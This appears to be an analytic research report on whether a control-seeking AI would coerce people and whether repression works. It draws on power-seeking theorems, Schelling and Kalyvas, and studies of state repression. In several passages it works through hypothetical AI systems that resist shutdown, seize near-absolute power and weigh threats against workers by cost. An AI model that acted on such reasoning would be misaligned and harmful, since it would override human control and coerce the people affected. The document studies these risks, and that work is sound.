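# Would AI Systems That Maximize Social Control Use Coercion, and Does Coercion Work?

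## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Coercion means changing what people do by threatening or imposing penalties, so that complying becomes their better option. Every state uses some coercion. Many accounts of AI catastrophe assume that a future ruler, either an AI system that seeks control over people or a government that uses AI, would use much more. They usually describe a police state that watches everyone, punishes disobedience brutally, and stays in power because brutality works.

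This picture is modeled on twentieth-century totalitarianism. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes regimes that demanded complete subservience and used mass violence, surveillance and intrusive policing to get it, because most people don't want to be subservient. Most of those regimes lasted only a few decades, and usually ended because of internal resistance, war or succession problems. *Why Orwell would hate AI*, from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, warns that AI could help a future dictator stay in power much longer, perhaps indefinitely.

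The picture contains three claims, and they can come apart:

1. A control-maximizing system would choose coercion. (Such a system is an AI whose objective, or whose route to its objective, is to make people's behavior predictable and compliant.)
2. Coercion delivers control.
3. AI makes coercion deliver more control than it does now.

Even if coercion delivers control, a capable system might choose another method that takes fewer resources. If coercion doesn't work, a system might still use it by mistake, or because it learned from human rulers who made the same mistake. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, including power. This gives a reason to expect such a system to seek power, but it doesn't settle whether the system would get obedience by threats, bribes or persuasion.

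Writers who worry about AI and tyranny do not always expect coercion. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a fictional 2035 in which the executives of two AI companies could seize the council that runs American AI development but don't need to, because their AI systems already steer every major decision through risk assessments and recommendations. The profile also explains that AI might make force easier to use for a ruler who preferred it, because seizing a government today takes many willing helpers, while a small group with a large AI workforce might need none.

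In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, listed four technologies that autocracies could turn on their citizens. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists them as autonomous weapon swarms, mass surveillance, years of personalized propaganda, and strategic advice from AI. Only the weapons and the surveillance have much to do with coercion. Propaganda changes what people want, and a system that was very good at it might have little need for the swarms.

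### Definitions

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a 1966 book, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished coercion from *brute force*, which gets an outcome by physical means that need no choice from the target, such as killing, imprisoning or disarming. "Brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration," he wrote. Knocking a man unconscious is brute force, but twisting his arm and easing off as long as he walks toward jail is coercion, because he has to choose to walk.

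The same instrument can serve either purpose. Prison, for example, can hold criminals or frighten would-be criminals. Schelling pointed out that full cells are a sign of success if the government wants to confine people, but a sign of failure if it wants to scare them.

Threats also differ in what the target must do, a distinction Schelling explains in *The Art of Commitment*. *Deterrence* is a threat meant to stop someone from starting an action, as when an army lays a minefield and waits. *Compellence* is a threat meant to make someone act or stop acting. For example, in June 1945 President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left a valley in northern Italy. Both kinds depend on an assurance, the implicit promise that those who comply will be spared. A deterrent demand is usually clear because the target only has to stay put, but a compellent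 demand needs a deadline and a stopping point. A demand to "cooperate" has neither, and Schelling called it "inexact and open-ended." This is a problem for any ruler who wants people to do more than refrain from acting.

*Repression* is a state's use or threat of physical sanctions against people in its territory to keep political power, as when police jail the organizers of a strike. This is close to the definition in *State Repression and Political Order* (Davenport 2007), a review of the statistical research. It excludes much ordinary law enforcement. *The Strategic Use of State Repression and Political Violence* (deMeritt 2016) notes that a state that threatens murderers is coercing them without repressing anyone. The definition also includes some brute force. Secret police who kill every member of an opposition cell have not changed those people's choices, though the killings may deter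 others. Statistics on repression usually combine coercion and brute force, so a fall in protest after a crackdown may mean that people became afraid, or that the protesters are dead or in prison.

*Selective violence* targets people for what they did, as when soldiers shoot a farmer who hid a rebel. *Indiscriminate violence* targets people for where they live or what group they belong to, as when soldiers burn the farmer's whole village. Kalyvas (2004), in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, argues that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive under conditions quite common in civil wars, and that it happens anyway because it takes far fewer resources than selective violence. Selective violence requires knowing who did what, which AI surveillance could make easier to find out.

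*Backlash* is a rise in resistance or disaffection that repression causes. *Political Control*, a review of how states get compliance (Hassan, Mattingly and Nugent 2021), describes a case from Saudi Arabia in which well-known activists went quiet after time in prison, while their engaged followers criticized the monarchy online more than before. Sun, Tyson and Ritter (2024) count protest as backlash only if it would not have happened without activists and bystanders seeing the repression and judging what it meant for them. Under this definition, a movement that was already growing before a massacre and kept growing at the same rate afterward does not count as backlash.

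*Co-optation* means winning compliance by sharing benefits, offices or influence, as when an autocrat lets opposition politicians into a powerless parliament and gives them access to state money. It can overlap with coercion, because whoever controls a benefit can threaten to take it away. Hassan and colleagues describe a mayor in a small Hungarian town who controlled places on a public-works program and threatened to take them away from people who did not support the mayor's candidate.

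The same review classes repression, indoctrination, infiltration of local organizations and the coercive use of welfare as political control, and treats them as tools that rulers choose from. According to Hassan and colleagues, regimes with institutions for co-optation tend to repress less, although this correlation does not establish that either co-optation or repression replaces the other. A control-maximizing system could choose from all of these tools.

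### What "works" can mean

People who say that repression works and people who say that it backfires often have different outcomes in mind. It helps to distinguish four. Short-run quiet means fewer protests or attacks over the next month. Survival means that the regime is still in power years later. Lasting obedience means that people keep complying after the threat is gone. Willing cooperation, the most demanding outcome, means that people supply effort, information and ideas that nobody could have ordered in detail.

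Research already gives reasons to treat these separately. deMeritt cites a 1996 study by Rasler in which repression reduced dissent in the short term but later brought people into mass demonstrations. Hassan and colleagues report that people in China who suffered violent repression during the Cultural Revolution had stronger antiregime attitudes some four decades later. The Communist Party held power throughout, so the violence seems to have hurt willing cooperation without hurting the regime's survival.

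The outcomes can differ widely, as an invented case shows. A government puts an AI system in charge of a mining town and orders it to end the monthly strikes. The system tracks attendance by camera and announces that any miner who misses a shift will lose the family's company house. It evicts forty families. There are no strikes the next month, so the policy is a complete success by the measure the government chose.

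Meanwhile, output per shift drops by a fifth. Miners no longer mention a pump that sounds wrong or a crack in a roof beam, and they no longer show new hires the quick way to do things. The two best engineers find work abroad. When a storm knocks out the cameras for a week, half the shift stays home. The system could also threaten people over output and safety reports, but then it would have to specify how many warnings a cooperative miner gives in a week, and the cameras cannot record a warning that a miner decides not to give. A ruler who doesn't need the miners' work could ignore all of this and look only at the number of strikes.

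### Why the evidence is hard to read

Davenport found that governments responded to dissent with repression in every statistical study of the subject, and called this pattern the "Law of Coercive Responsiveness" because it was so stable. Studies of how repression affects dissent, by contrast, have had conflicting results. Repression lowered dissent in some and raised it in others. Some found an effect that switched direction, and some found no effect. One found an inverted U, the pattern behind the threshold effect (the claim that repression raises resistance up to some level of violence and lowers it beyond that level). Davenport named this combination of consistent and conflicting findings the "Punishment Puzzle," and nine years later deMeritt reported that it was still unsolved.

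Part of the trouble is that governments target their repression, sending police where they expect unrest. The provinces with the most police will then also have the most protest, and a careless reader could conclude that police cause protest.

The same data leave out many of coercion's successes, because a successful threat does not have to be carried out. Schelling's example is Denmark, which came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, although violence had made the Danes submit. A count of killings would show little coercion in occupied Denmark.

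In *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, Ritter and Conrad explain how this biases statistics on repression. Curfews, surveillance and early arrests stop some groups before they march, so the data contain repression without dissent. Other groups stay home because they expect to be beaten, so the data contain neither. The groups that march anyway are unusually resolute. Recorded crackdowns therefore test repression against its most determined opponents, which makes it look less effective than it is.

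Other biases make coercion look more effective than it is. In many of the models that Davenport reviews, leaders weigh costs, benefits and the odds of success before they act. If real leaders do that, they crack down mostly when they expect to win, and easy cases are overrepresented in the record. Protest waves also fade by themselves, so a government that cracks down at the peak gets credit for a decline that was coming anyway. And an observer who assumes that every quiet dictatorship is quiet out of fear will count indifferent or contented people as successes of coercion. It is hard to know in advance which of these errors is largest in a given dataset.

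The frequency of repression is weak evidence that it works. Research on why states persist with it gives little support to the idea that they do so because it succeeds. In *The States Must Be Crazy*, Davenport and Loyle examine this persistence using official records of the US government's actions against the Republic of New Africa, a Black Nationalist organization of the late 1960s and early 1970s. *The Death and Life of State Repression*, which draws on a database of repressive spells from 1976 to 2006, finds that repression tends to persist, is mostly non-adaptive, and rarely changes unless something disturbs the ruling group. deMeritt suggests a practical reason why governments favor repression: concessions take time and resources, while the police are already on the payroll.

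A better way around the selection problem is a *natural experiment*, in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides who is exposed to something, so that researchers can estimate its effect. If a commander drew lots to decide which villages to search, the searched and unsearched villages would differ beforehand only by luck. If the number of attacks later differed by too much to be luck, the searches would be the cause.

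Ritter and Conrad used the weather in this way. They asked how dissent affects repression, not whether repression quiets dissent, but their results show how much a raw correlation can hide. They reasoned that rain keeps some protesters at home but doesn't stop police from carrying out orders. If repression still varies with rainfall, the change in dissent should explain it. They matched daily rainfall to records of dissent and repression in African provinces from 1990 to 2012.

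The final figures come from *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (Ritter and Monroe 2024), a correction by the same two researchers, one of them under a new surname. In the raw data, each additional event of dissent in a province on a given day was associated with a rise of 0.233 in the measure of repression. The estimate based on rainfall is 0.271 for democracies. For non-democracies, where governments are more likely to repress in advance, it is 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The raw figure, based on about six million province-days, hid this difference because it combined the two groups.

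In the corrected results for African democracies and US states, more rain was associated with slightly more dissent once the model accounted for annual rainfall. This contradicts the design's assumption that rain discourages protest, so the estimate for non-democracies deserves more trust than the one for democracies.

The report begins with theory, covering the arguments for and against expecting a control-seeking system to coerce, and then accounts of when threats produce obedience. Comparisons of whole wars and crackdowns come next. They cover the largest outcomes but are the most affected by the selection problem. Data from villages and districts, some of it from natural experiments, allow cleaner comparisons on a smaller scale, and studies of individuals and families detect effects that take years to appear. The evidence about AI itself comes last, drawn from states that use it for surveillance,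 learning programs that play repeated games, and language models in simulated conflicts and societies. All of this bears on which limits on coercion would remain if machines did the monitoring and enforcement.

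## Why a system seeking control might or might not coerce

The argument for expecting AI systems to seek control over people starts from instrumental convergence. This tendency leads to coercion only if the system seeks power over people in particular and rates threats as a better way to hold that power than the alternatives.

### Early statements of instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives," tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, gives the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot will resist being switched off, because then it could no longer play chess. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, because more space, energy and matter help with almost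 any goal, and its goal of playing chess gives it no reason to avoid hurting anyone.

Most of this is not coercion, because a robot that steals computing time or blocks access to its plug doesn't depend on anyone's choices. Deterrent threats come up once in the talk, as an exception to the rule that systems protect their goals from change. A system in a conflict might add the goal of retaliating against anyone who harms it, even if retaliating also harms the system, and reveal this goal to deter attacks.

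The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence*, Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. Even a system whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats. People might be threats, and they are made of matter the system could use. Bostrom's argument therefore predicts brute force, but it gives little support to the idea of a machine police state, because a system that kills people for their atoms does not need their obedience.

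### The theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a *Markov decision process*, a model in which an agent moves among states by choosing actions. The current state and the action determine the probability of each next state, and a reward function assigns a number to every state. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes reward. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

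They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to do well from there, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer influence, and E is the average over reward functions. The leading fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

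In the theorem, "most reward functions" means most of the ways to assign a given set of rewards to the possible outcomes. Suppose an agent cares about its long-run average reward and can end up in one of four states, one of which is shutdown. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 4 in only six of them. In the other eighteen, the agent does best by staying on. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man with the usual score removed. Running into the nearest ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run patterns, so most reward functions favor staying alive.

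The proof covers agents that follow optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, fully visible to the agent. It requires the larger set of options to contain a relabeled copy of the smaller one. It also counts every shuffle of the rewards equally, although designers try to choose good rewards, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They add that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and according to a later note to the paper, optimal policies can differ in kind from the ones real systems learn. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the result beyond optimal policies to many decision procedures that can be redirected toward different targets, including some that learn.

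The theorem's largest gap on the question of coercion is that an agent can gain power in its sense without controlling anyone, for example by merely staying switched on. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care about the distant future would tend to gather resources at others' expense. But they write that they do not yet formally understand when, or why, seeking power disempowers anyone else.

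### When one position gives more power than another

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision trees instead of assigning a reward to each state. The agent makes choices at some points in the tree, chance determines what happens at others, and each path ends in a final outcome. Each strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Having more power means having a larger set of lotteries that the agent can still bring about from its position in the tree.

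Tarsney gives "larger" four precise definitions and tests each on a randomly generated agent. The agent maximizes expected value according to goals drawn from a distribution that favors no outcome over another and rules out no pattern of goals except total indifference.

- *Inclusion*: position A offers every lottery that B offers, and some more. The random agent is more likely to choose A than B.
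- *Interiority*: A extends B's set in every direction, as extra money might if it helped with any project at all. The random agent chooses A with probability 1.
- *Permuted inclusion*: A's set contains B's after a relabeling of the outcomes. The random agent is at least as likely to choose A, but perhaps no more likely.
- *Permuted interiority*: A extends the relabeled set in every direction. The random agent is more likely to choose A.

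These results also imply that an agent may take risks to reach a more powerful position. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so neither of the resulting positions is larger in any of the four senses. Tarsney proves that any measure that ranked every pair of positions would sometimes give the wrong prediction unless we knew more about the agent's goals.

The proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence over ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0 takes the first option, which gives it an expected value of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 takes the second, which gives it 1/4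 instead of 1/9.

Rulers differ in the same way. A ruler who will accept anything except a revolution wants a veto, and threats can provide something like one by deterring a single act. A ruler who wants one particular society has to get people to build it. That requires compellence, and vague compellent demands are hard to enforce. Knowing that both rulers want power wouldn't tell us which kind of control they'd try to build.

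The ranking problem shrinks as a position approaches *absolute power*, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position has a higher expected value for any goal, and one close to absolute power is nearly as good. An agent with a real chance at such a position may accept large sacrifices and risks to reach it, unless it already expects to do very well otherwise. Instrumental convergence is therefore most predictive for the AI system that worries people most, one that could plausibly overpower everyone else. It is much less predictive in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and means giving up other good things.

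### Useful is not the same as pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue power, and that they would seek enough of it to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Arguments that power-seeking would lead to catastrophe need the third claim, but Thorstad thinks the usual arguments mostly support the first.

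An agent may not pursue something that would be useful to it, and one reason is that it has other goals. Money would help Thorstad with many projects, but concern for the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law would keep Thorstad from robbing a bank even with no chance of getting caught. Gallow gives a second reason, which applies even to an agent with a single goal, that the useful thing may take too much time to get. Being a billionaire would be useful to Gallow, but becoming one would take time that Gallow values more. A system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail at that goal if it stopped to gather resources first.

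Thorstad also objects to the shuffling of rewards. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either designers can make agents safe by adding enough harmless states, or the number of states is poor evidence of what a sensible agent would do. Thorstad's other example is a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make the person prefer robbery, but that doesn't show that the original person was close to being a robber.

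I find the attack on shuffling convincing, but Tarsney has a good answer to the point about several goals. Tarsney grants that an agent might have a basic aversion to seeking power, in which case we couldn't be certain how it would behave. But if we know nothing about its basic preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the overall tendency to seek power may remain. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry.

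The bank example also doesn't show that having several goals is enough to restrain an agent, because Thorstad's scruples all concern other people. An agent that wanted digits of pi, a tidy warehouse and faster chips would have several goals, and power would help it achieve all of them. Caring about the people it would harm is what restrains an agent, so the dispute depends on whether training reliably produces that concern.

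Thorstad expects that it will, at least well enough to rule out the worst cases, and reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o refused in conversation to give everyone tumors in order to cure cancer faster. This is weak evidence, because an answer to a hypothetical question doesn't show what a system would do if it had the means to act and something to gain. Tarsney leaves open what goals future agents will have. The formal work supports the forecast that an agent will probably try to take near-absolute power if it cares little about people and that power is within reach.

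### From power to coercion

A system that pursues power over people might get it without a contest. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who all like the same toppings and are so deferential that any of them could change the order by suggesting something else. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has threatened anyone. Power becomes a contest, at least in part, when people want different things and won't defer. A system facing such people could threaten them, but it would have other options.

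*Persuasion* changes what people want, so they comply even when nobody is watching. It is hardest when the demand plainly hurts them, and someone else can always try to change their minds again.

*Deception* gets compliance from people who don't know there is anything to resist, which suits a system that is still weak and would lose an open fight. A threat works only if the target knows about it, so making one reveals the conflict. But deception is also risky, because lies accumulate and a single discovery can turn many people against the system at once.

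A system that uses *co-optation* shares some of its gains with people, which gives them a reason to volunteer information and effort. But they may demand more once they notice how much the system depends on them.

*Brute force* works even on people who would rather die than obey. It can clear a building or disarm a militia, but it can't get a surgeon to operate well.

*Making people unnecessary* means automating the work that gives them leverage. If machines run a power plant, for example, people can't shut it down by going on strike. They could still sabotage it, so the system might also need guards or walls.

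Coercion has an advantage over other methods of control in a fairly narrow set of cases. The system must need something that people won't give in exchange for anything it is willing to offer, it must be able to see whether they have complied, and they must believe that complying will spare them the threatened harm. Otherwise, another method will often work better. Gallow's analysis gives a slight reason to expect a system to avoid threats. It finds that agents with randomly selected desires are biased toward choices that leave less to chance, and the outcome of a threat depends on how the threatened person responds. It is unclear how far this bias would carry over to a real system.

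### An example with numbers

A hypothetical AI system runs a port, and its only goal is to maximize the value of the cargo moved before some end date. It can keep the port working in three ways. It can threaten the dockworkers, but it would have to pay to monitor them, and output would fall by 30% because frightened workers do only what the cameras can check. It can pay each worker a $40,000 annual bonus, which keeps output at its full level without monitoring. Or it can buy machines that match a worker's full output, which cost $300,000 per job up front and $10,000 a year in upkeep.

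The table gives the system's total gain per job, in thousands of dollars, with no discounting. Output is the yearly value of one worker's full effort minus ordinary wages, and the machines produce the same amount before upkeep.

| Monitoring per year | Output per year | Horizon | Threats | Bonuses | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5 years | 100 | **300** | 150 |
| 5 | 100 | 5 years | **325** | 300 | 150 |
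| 5 | 200 | 5 years | 675 | **800** | 650 |
| 5 | 100 | 20 years | 1,300 | 1,200 | **1,500** |

Threats are the best choice in the second row because monitoring is cheap. They stop being the best choice in the third because labor is more valuable, so losing 30% of output costs twice as much. Threats beat bonuses when the cost of monitoring plus 30% of output is less than the bonus. A long horizon favors machines because they take time to repay their purchase price. In the fourth row, they earn $25,000 a year more than threats and repay it after twelve years.

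Changing the numbers can change the ranking. If fear cut output by only 10%, threats would also rank first in the third row, with 875 against 800. The actual loss would have to be measured, and it surely differs between hauling crates and inspecting a crane. A persuasion campaign that cost $20,000 per worker and secured full, willing effort for the whole period would rank first in every row.

AI progress that makes monitoring cheap would probably make machines cheaper too. If machines were $100,000 per job instead of $300,000, they would do better than threats in the second row even over five years (350 against 325). Better surveillance alone therefore isn't enough to predict that a system will be more coercive.

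### Control as a means and control as an end

The port system needs compliance only because it needs cargo moved. Once machines do the work and nobody can interfere, it has no reason to keep threatening the dockworkers. It might leave them alone, but it might also demolish their houses to widen the port, since it neither needs nor cares about them. If it couldn't rule out resistance, it might keep up some monitoring that takes few resources, or build a wall and stop monitoring.

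A system that values control for its own sake would have a reason to keep controlling people even when this served no other goal. Its methods would depend on how its objective measured control. If it minimized disobedient acts, it could confine, sedate or kill people, since each would make them less able to disobey. If it maximized the number of orders obeyed, it would need people alive and able to act, and it might issue pointless orders forever. If it maximized the predictability of behavior, it would have a reason to replace threats with drugs, conditioning or severe limits on people's options, because a threatened person might still choose to do something the system didn't expect.

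Coercion would thus often be temporary for both kinds of system, useful while people could still resist or still had something the system needed. But a system whose objective rewarded the act of yielding to a threat would keep making threats. A system that had used the commitment Omohundro describes, writing retaliation into its own goals to deter attacks, might do the same. That goal would remain even after no one could attack the system, and the system could go on punishing people for what they had done before.

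## Theories of when threats produce obedience

In the port example, threats kept the dockworkers working, though less well. In practice, many threats produce no compliance. The theories below explain why, and each has implications for a ruler who knows far more about people than past rulers did.

### Credibility and assurance

A threat fails when the target doesn't believe the coercer will carry it out. Schelling takes an example from the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica*, in which a pirate captain puts a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The captive stays silent because he knows he couldn't tell the captain anything with his throat cut.

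Compellent threats run into this problem more than deterrent ones. A deterrent such as a trip-wire can threaten damage far out of proportion to what it protects, because if it works it never goes off. To compel, a coercer usually has to start the punishment and continue it until the target acts, so the coercer must be able to tolerate it too.

A threat also fails without assurance, when the target expects to suffer even if they obey. Schelling once tried to improve a child's behavior by hinting at a father's wrath, and another child ruined the attempt by pointing out that "Daddy's mad already." In deterrence, the coercer proves the assurance over time by not shooting people who stay put. Assurance is harder to give in compellence, because a person who retreats a mile on demand can't know whether a demand for a second mile will follow.

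*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion in international politics, argues that coercers face an "assurance dilemma," because the steps that make a threat credible and severe also make the promise of relief harder to believe. When a coercer attaches one punishment to several demands, meeting one of them may not end the punishment. South Africa's government refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s partly because it expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. An ally or faction with harsher aims may also punish the target despite the coercer's promise. And a concession can reveal a secret that makes the coercer want more, so a target with something to hide may prefer to defy the threat.

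The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how a threat can fail for lack of assurance. Hackers linked to North Korea encrypted the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 to restore them. A week later, only about 300 victims had paid. Many doubted, correctly, that paying would get their files back. Some victims probably had backups, so mistrust may explain only part of the low payment rate.

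In 1941, the United States restricted oil exports that made up about 80 percent of Japan's supply. Japan's ambassador offered concessions in August, and President Roosevelt responded with two new conditions. In November, when a deal was again possible, Roosevelt added ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and went to war. The book acknowledges that no theory of coercion can fully explain that decision.

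Better information would help a ruler with one part of this problem, because knowing who complied allows the ruler to spare them. Before Libya agreed to give up its weapons programs in 2003, American and British officials privately showed the Libyans how much they already knew, which made confessing less dangerous. A government with excellent surveillance could do the same with its citizens. But it would also find more offenses to punish, and if it had no rivals, it could break its promises at little risk. Surveillance would not by itself give it a reason to spare people who complied.

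### The compliance condition

A simple formula combines credibility and assurance. It builds on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's theory of deterrence, in which people commit a crime when its profit outweighs the pain of the punishment. Kalyvas takes the same theory as a starting point in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). The formula also accounts for the chance that people who disobey escape punishment and the chance that people who obey are punished anyway.

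- *b* is what a person gains by resisting.
- *S* is the severity of the punishment, in the same units.
- *p1* is the chance of punishment for someone who resists, as that person sees it.
- *p0* is the chance of punishment for someone who complies.

Resisting is worth b − p1 × S on average, and complying is worth −p0 × S. A person who picks the better of the two complies when

(p1 − p0) × S > b

A credible threat raises p1, and a credible assurance lowers p0. The table shows how severe the punishment must be when b = 20.

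| Punishment | p1 | p0 | Severity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 0.40 | 0.05 | above about 57 |
| Indiscriminate | 0.40 | 0.35 | above 400 |
| Fully random | 0.40 | 0.40 | no severity is enough |
| Selective, with near-perfect information | 0.95 | 0.01 | above about 21 |

Resisters face the same 40% risk of punishment in the first three rows. Indiscriminate punishment has to be seven times as severe as selective punishment because obeying reduces the risk by only a seventh as much. In the last row, which describes a very well-informed ruler, a penalty barely larger than the gain from resisting is enough, so such a ruler could secure obedience with a fine even where a badly informed ruler could not do so with a prison sentence.

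Rulers can't simply raise S to make up for poor information. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* points out that if robbers faced the death penalty, they might start murdering their victims, since murder would add nothing to the sentence. A ruler who wants to deter several offenses has to save the harshest punishments for the worst ones.

The formula also leaves out several things that matter in real conflicts, starting with anger. Kalyvas cites research on homicide in which many killers acted in a passion and did not care about sanctions, and notes the argument that threats can make people want to disobey. In the formula, anger would make b grow with S. Suppose every 100 units of severity add 6 to b. Selective punishment still works, but S must exceed about 69 instead of 57. Indiscriminate punishment never works, because each increase in S adds more to people's anger than to their reason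 to obey.

Rebels can also change the probabilities by protecting people who join them. Kalyvas draws on a study of Poland under German occupation, where members of the underground had better identity papers than other people and ready answers for the police. Their organization could hide them or give their families money for bribes. People outside it often assumed that the Germans would release them once their innocence became clear, a mistake that could be fatal. If joining the resistance lowers p1 to 0.30 while p0 stays at 0.35, increasing S makes resisting more attractive. Resisting is better than complying by 25 when S is 100, and by 40 when S is 400.

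Finally, the formula treats punishment as the ruler's choice, although other people have to carry it out and may refuse. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a "punisher's dilemma" that other researchers identified. The more serious the threat to the regime, the more it must pay its enforcers, and if the required pay is too high, nobody believes the regime's threat of repression.

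### Kalyvas on information and control

The gap between p1 and p0 depends on knowing who did what, which is very hard to find out in a civil war. Kalyvas describes an area of 43,000 square miles in the occupied Soviet Union, with more than 1,500 villages and collective farms, where the Germans had fewer than 1,700 men for security duties and assigned only 300 of them to active measures against the partisans. An army spread so thinly can't watch people itself, so it needs villagers to tell it who is helping the enemy.

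Villagers often have their own reasons to denounce a neighbor, such as a grudge, but the neighbor's family may retaliate by denouncing them to the other side. In Kalyvas's model, a villager denounces a rival when x > q × y, where x is the satisfaction of having the rival killed, y is the harm of being killed in return, and q is the chance of that retaliation. In Kalyvas's example, x = 33 and y = 100, so a villager denounces a rival only if the chance of retaliation is below 33%.

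That chance depends on which side controls the village, and this produces some unexpected predictions:

- *Full control by one side.* Few people help the enemy, because the controlling side can detect them directly. It has little reason to kill anyone, so any violence is likely to be indiscriminate and to come from the other side.
- *Control mostly by one side.* Some people still help the enemy, and others feel safe enough to denounce them. Selective violence should be highest here.
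- *Evenly divided control.* Many people help both sides, but nobody dares to denounce anyone. Selective violence should be rare, although both armies want it most in these villages.

Selective violence doesn't have to be very accurate. A Vietnamese villager recalled that the Vietcong executed four people as paid government agents, and that nobody could figure out whether they really were agents. Because p1 and p0 are beliefs, such killings can still deter as long as people believe the killers choose their victims for a reason. This also means that if a government relies on a system nobody understands, even accurate punishment may look random if people can't see why the system punishes some of them.

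Kalyvas argues that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive in civil war because it makes compliance almost as dangerous as resistance, and people can turn to the other side. Kalyvas calls this a conjecture, since nobody had compared similar places with and without such violence. The argument may also not apply to a dictator without a rival, because people with no alternative may become passive. According to Hassan and colleagues, research by Tapscott suggests that unpredictable repression can undermine organized resistance because it is arbitrary.

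Collective punishment can also contain an assurance, but to a whole village rather than an individual. In March 1944, the German authorities in Greece announced that they would hang three residents of the nearest village after any act of sabotage, unless someone arrested the saboteurs within 48 hours or the villagers proved that they had actively discouraged sabotage. A single innocent villager could do little to avoid being hanged, but villagers acting together could prevent the hangings if they knew who the saboteurs were and dared to stop them. Hassan and colleagues cite work by Rozenas in which fear of collective retribution leads communities to police themselves.

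Kalyvas's theory predicts little killing under a well-informed ruler in full control, because few people would resist and the ruler would catch most who did. It also predicts peace in villages where control is evenly divided, because nobody there will inform. But a government that could identify rebel helpers from phone records or drone footage wouldn't need informers, so better surveillance might bring selective killing to these villages. Kalyvas was skeptical of such sources because he thought photographs and captured documents were hard to interpret and of limited value in contested areas. He wrote this in 2006, when armies had far weaker tools for analyzing them.

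### Zhukov on outbidding the other side

A government with poor information can also use so much violence that it hits enough of the right people by chance. Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, explains when this could succeed. In this theory, the government and the rebels both need food, recruits and information from civilians, who care about their own safety above all. Civilians can support either side or stay neutral. Neutrality isn't necessarily safest, because neutral people may suffer violence from both sides, while each side's supporters suffer it mainly from the other.

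Each side therefore tries to make supporting its opponent more dangerous than supporting itself. Zhukov writes that "violence is a substitute for information." He imagines rebels who hit three government supporters with every four bullets, and a government that hits only one rebel supporter with every four. The government has to fire three times as many bullets to do the same damage, and most of them may hit innocent people.

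The contest ends when one side can't keep up. Suppose the rebels can fire at most 100 bullets a month, which hit 75 government supporters. If the government fires 200 bullets and hits 50 rebel supporters, the rebels can more than match it, and civilians have reason to join them. If it fires 400 and hits 100, supporting the rebels becomes the more dangerous choice, even though the government has wasted 300 bullets and may have killed far more bystanders. Civilians then stop helping the rebels, who can't replace the fighters they lose, and the rebellion collapses.

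This is the threshold effect, and the threshold here is 300 bullets. A government whose laws, norms or ammunition limit it to 250 bullets will never reach it, so any force it uses makes the rebellion worse. Neither side knows the other's limit until they fight. Zhukov's estimates from Chechnya and dozens of other countries mostly show such a threshold.

Zhukov and Kalyvas disagree less than they seem to. Kalyvas makes an exception for when one side is far more powerful, and a government that can pass Zhukov's threshold usually has that advantage. The weaker part of Zhukov's argument is the assumption that civilians think mainly of safety. Zhukov later relaxes it, accepting that rebels who offer money, ideas or charismatic leaders can keep supporters even under severe pressure. Weapons and money from abroad also raise the threshold, because local civilians can't withhold them.

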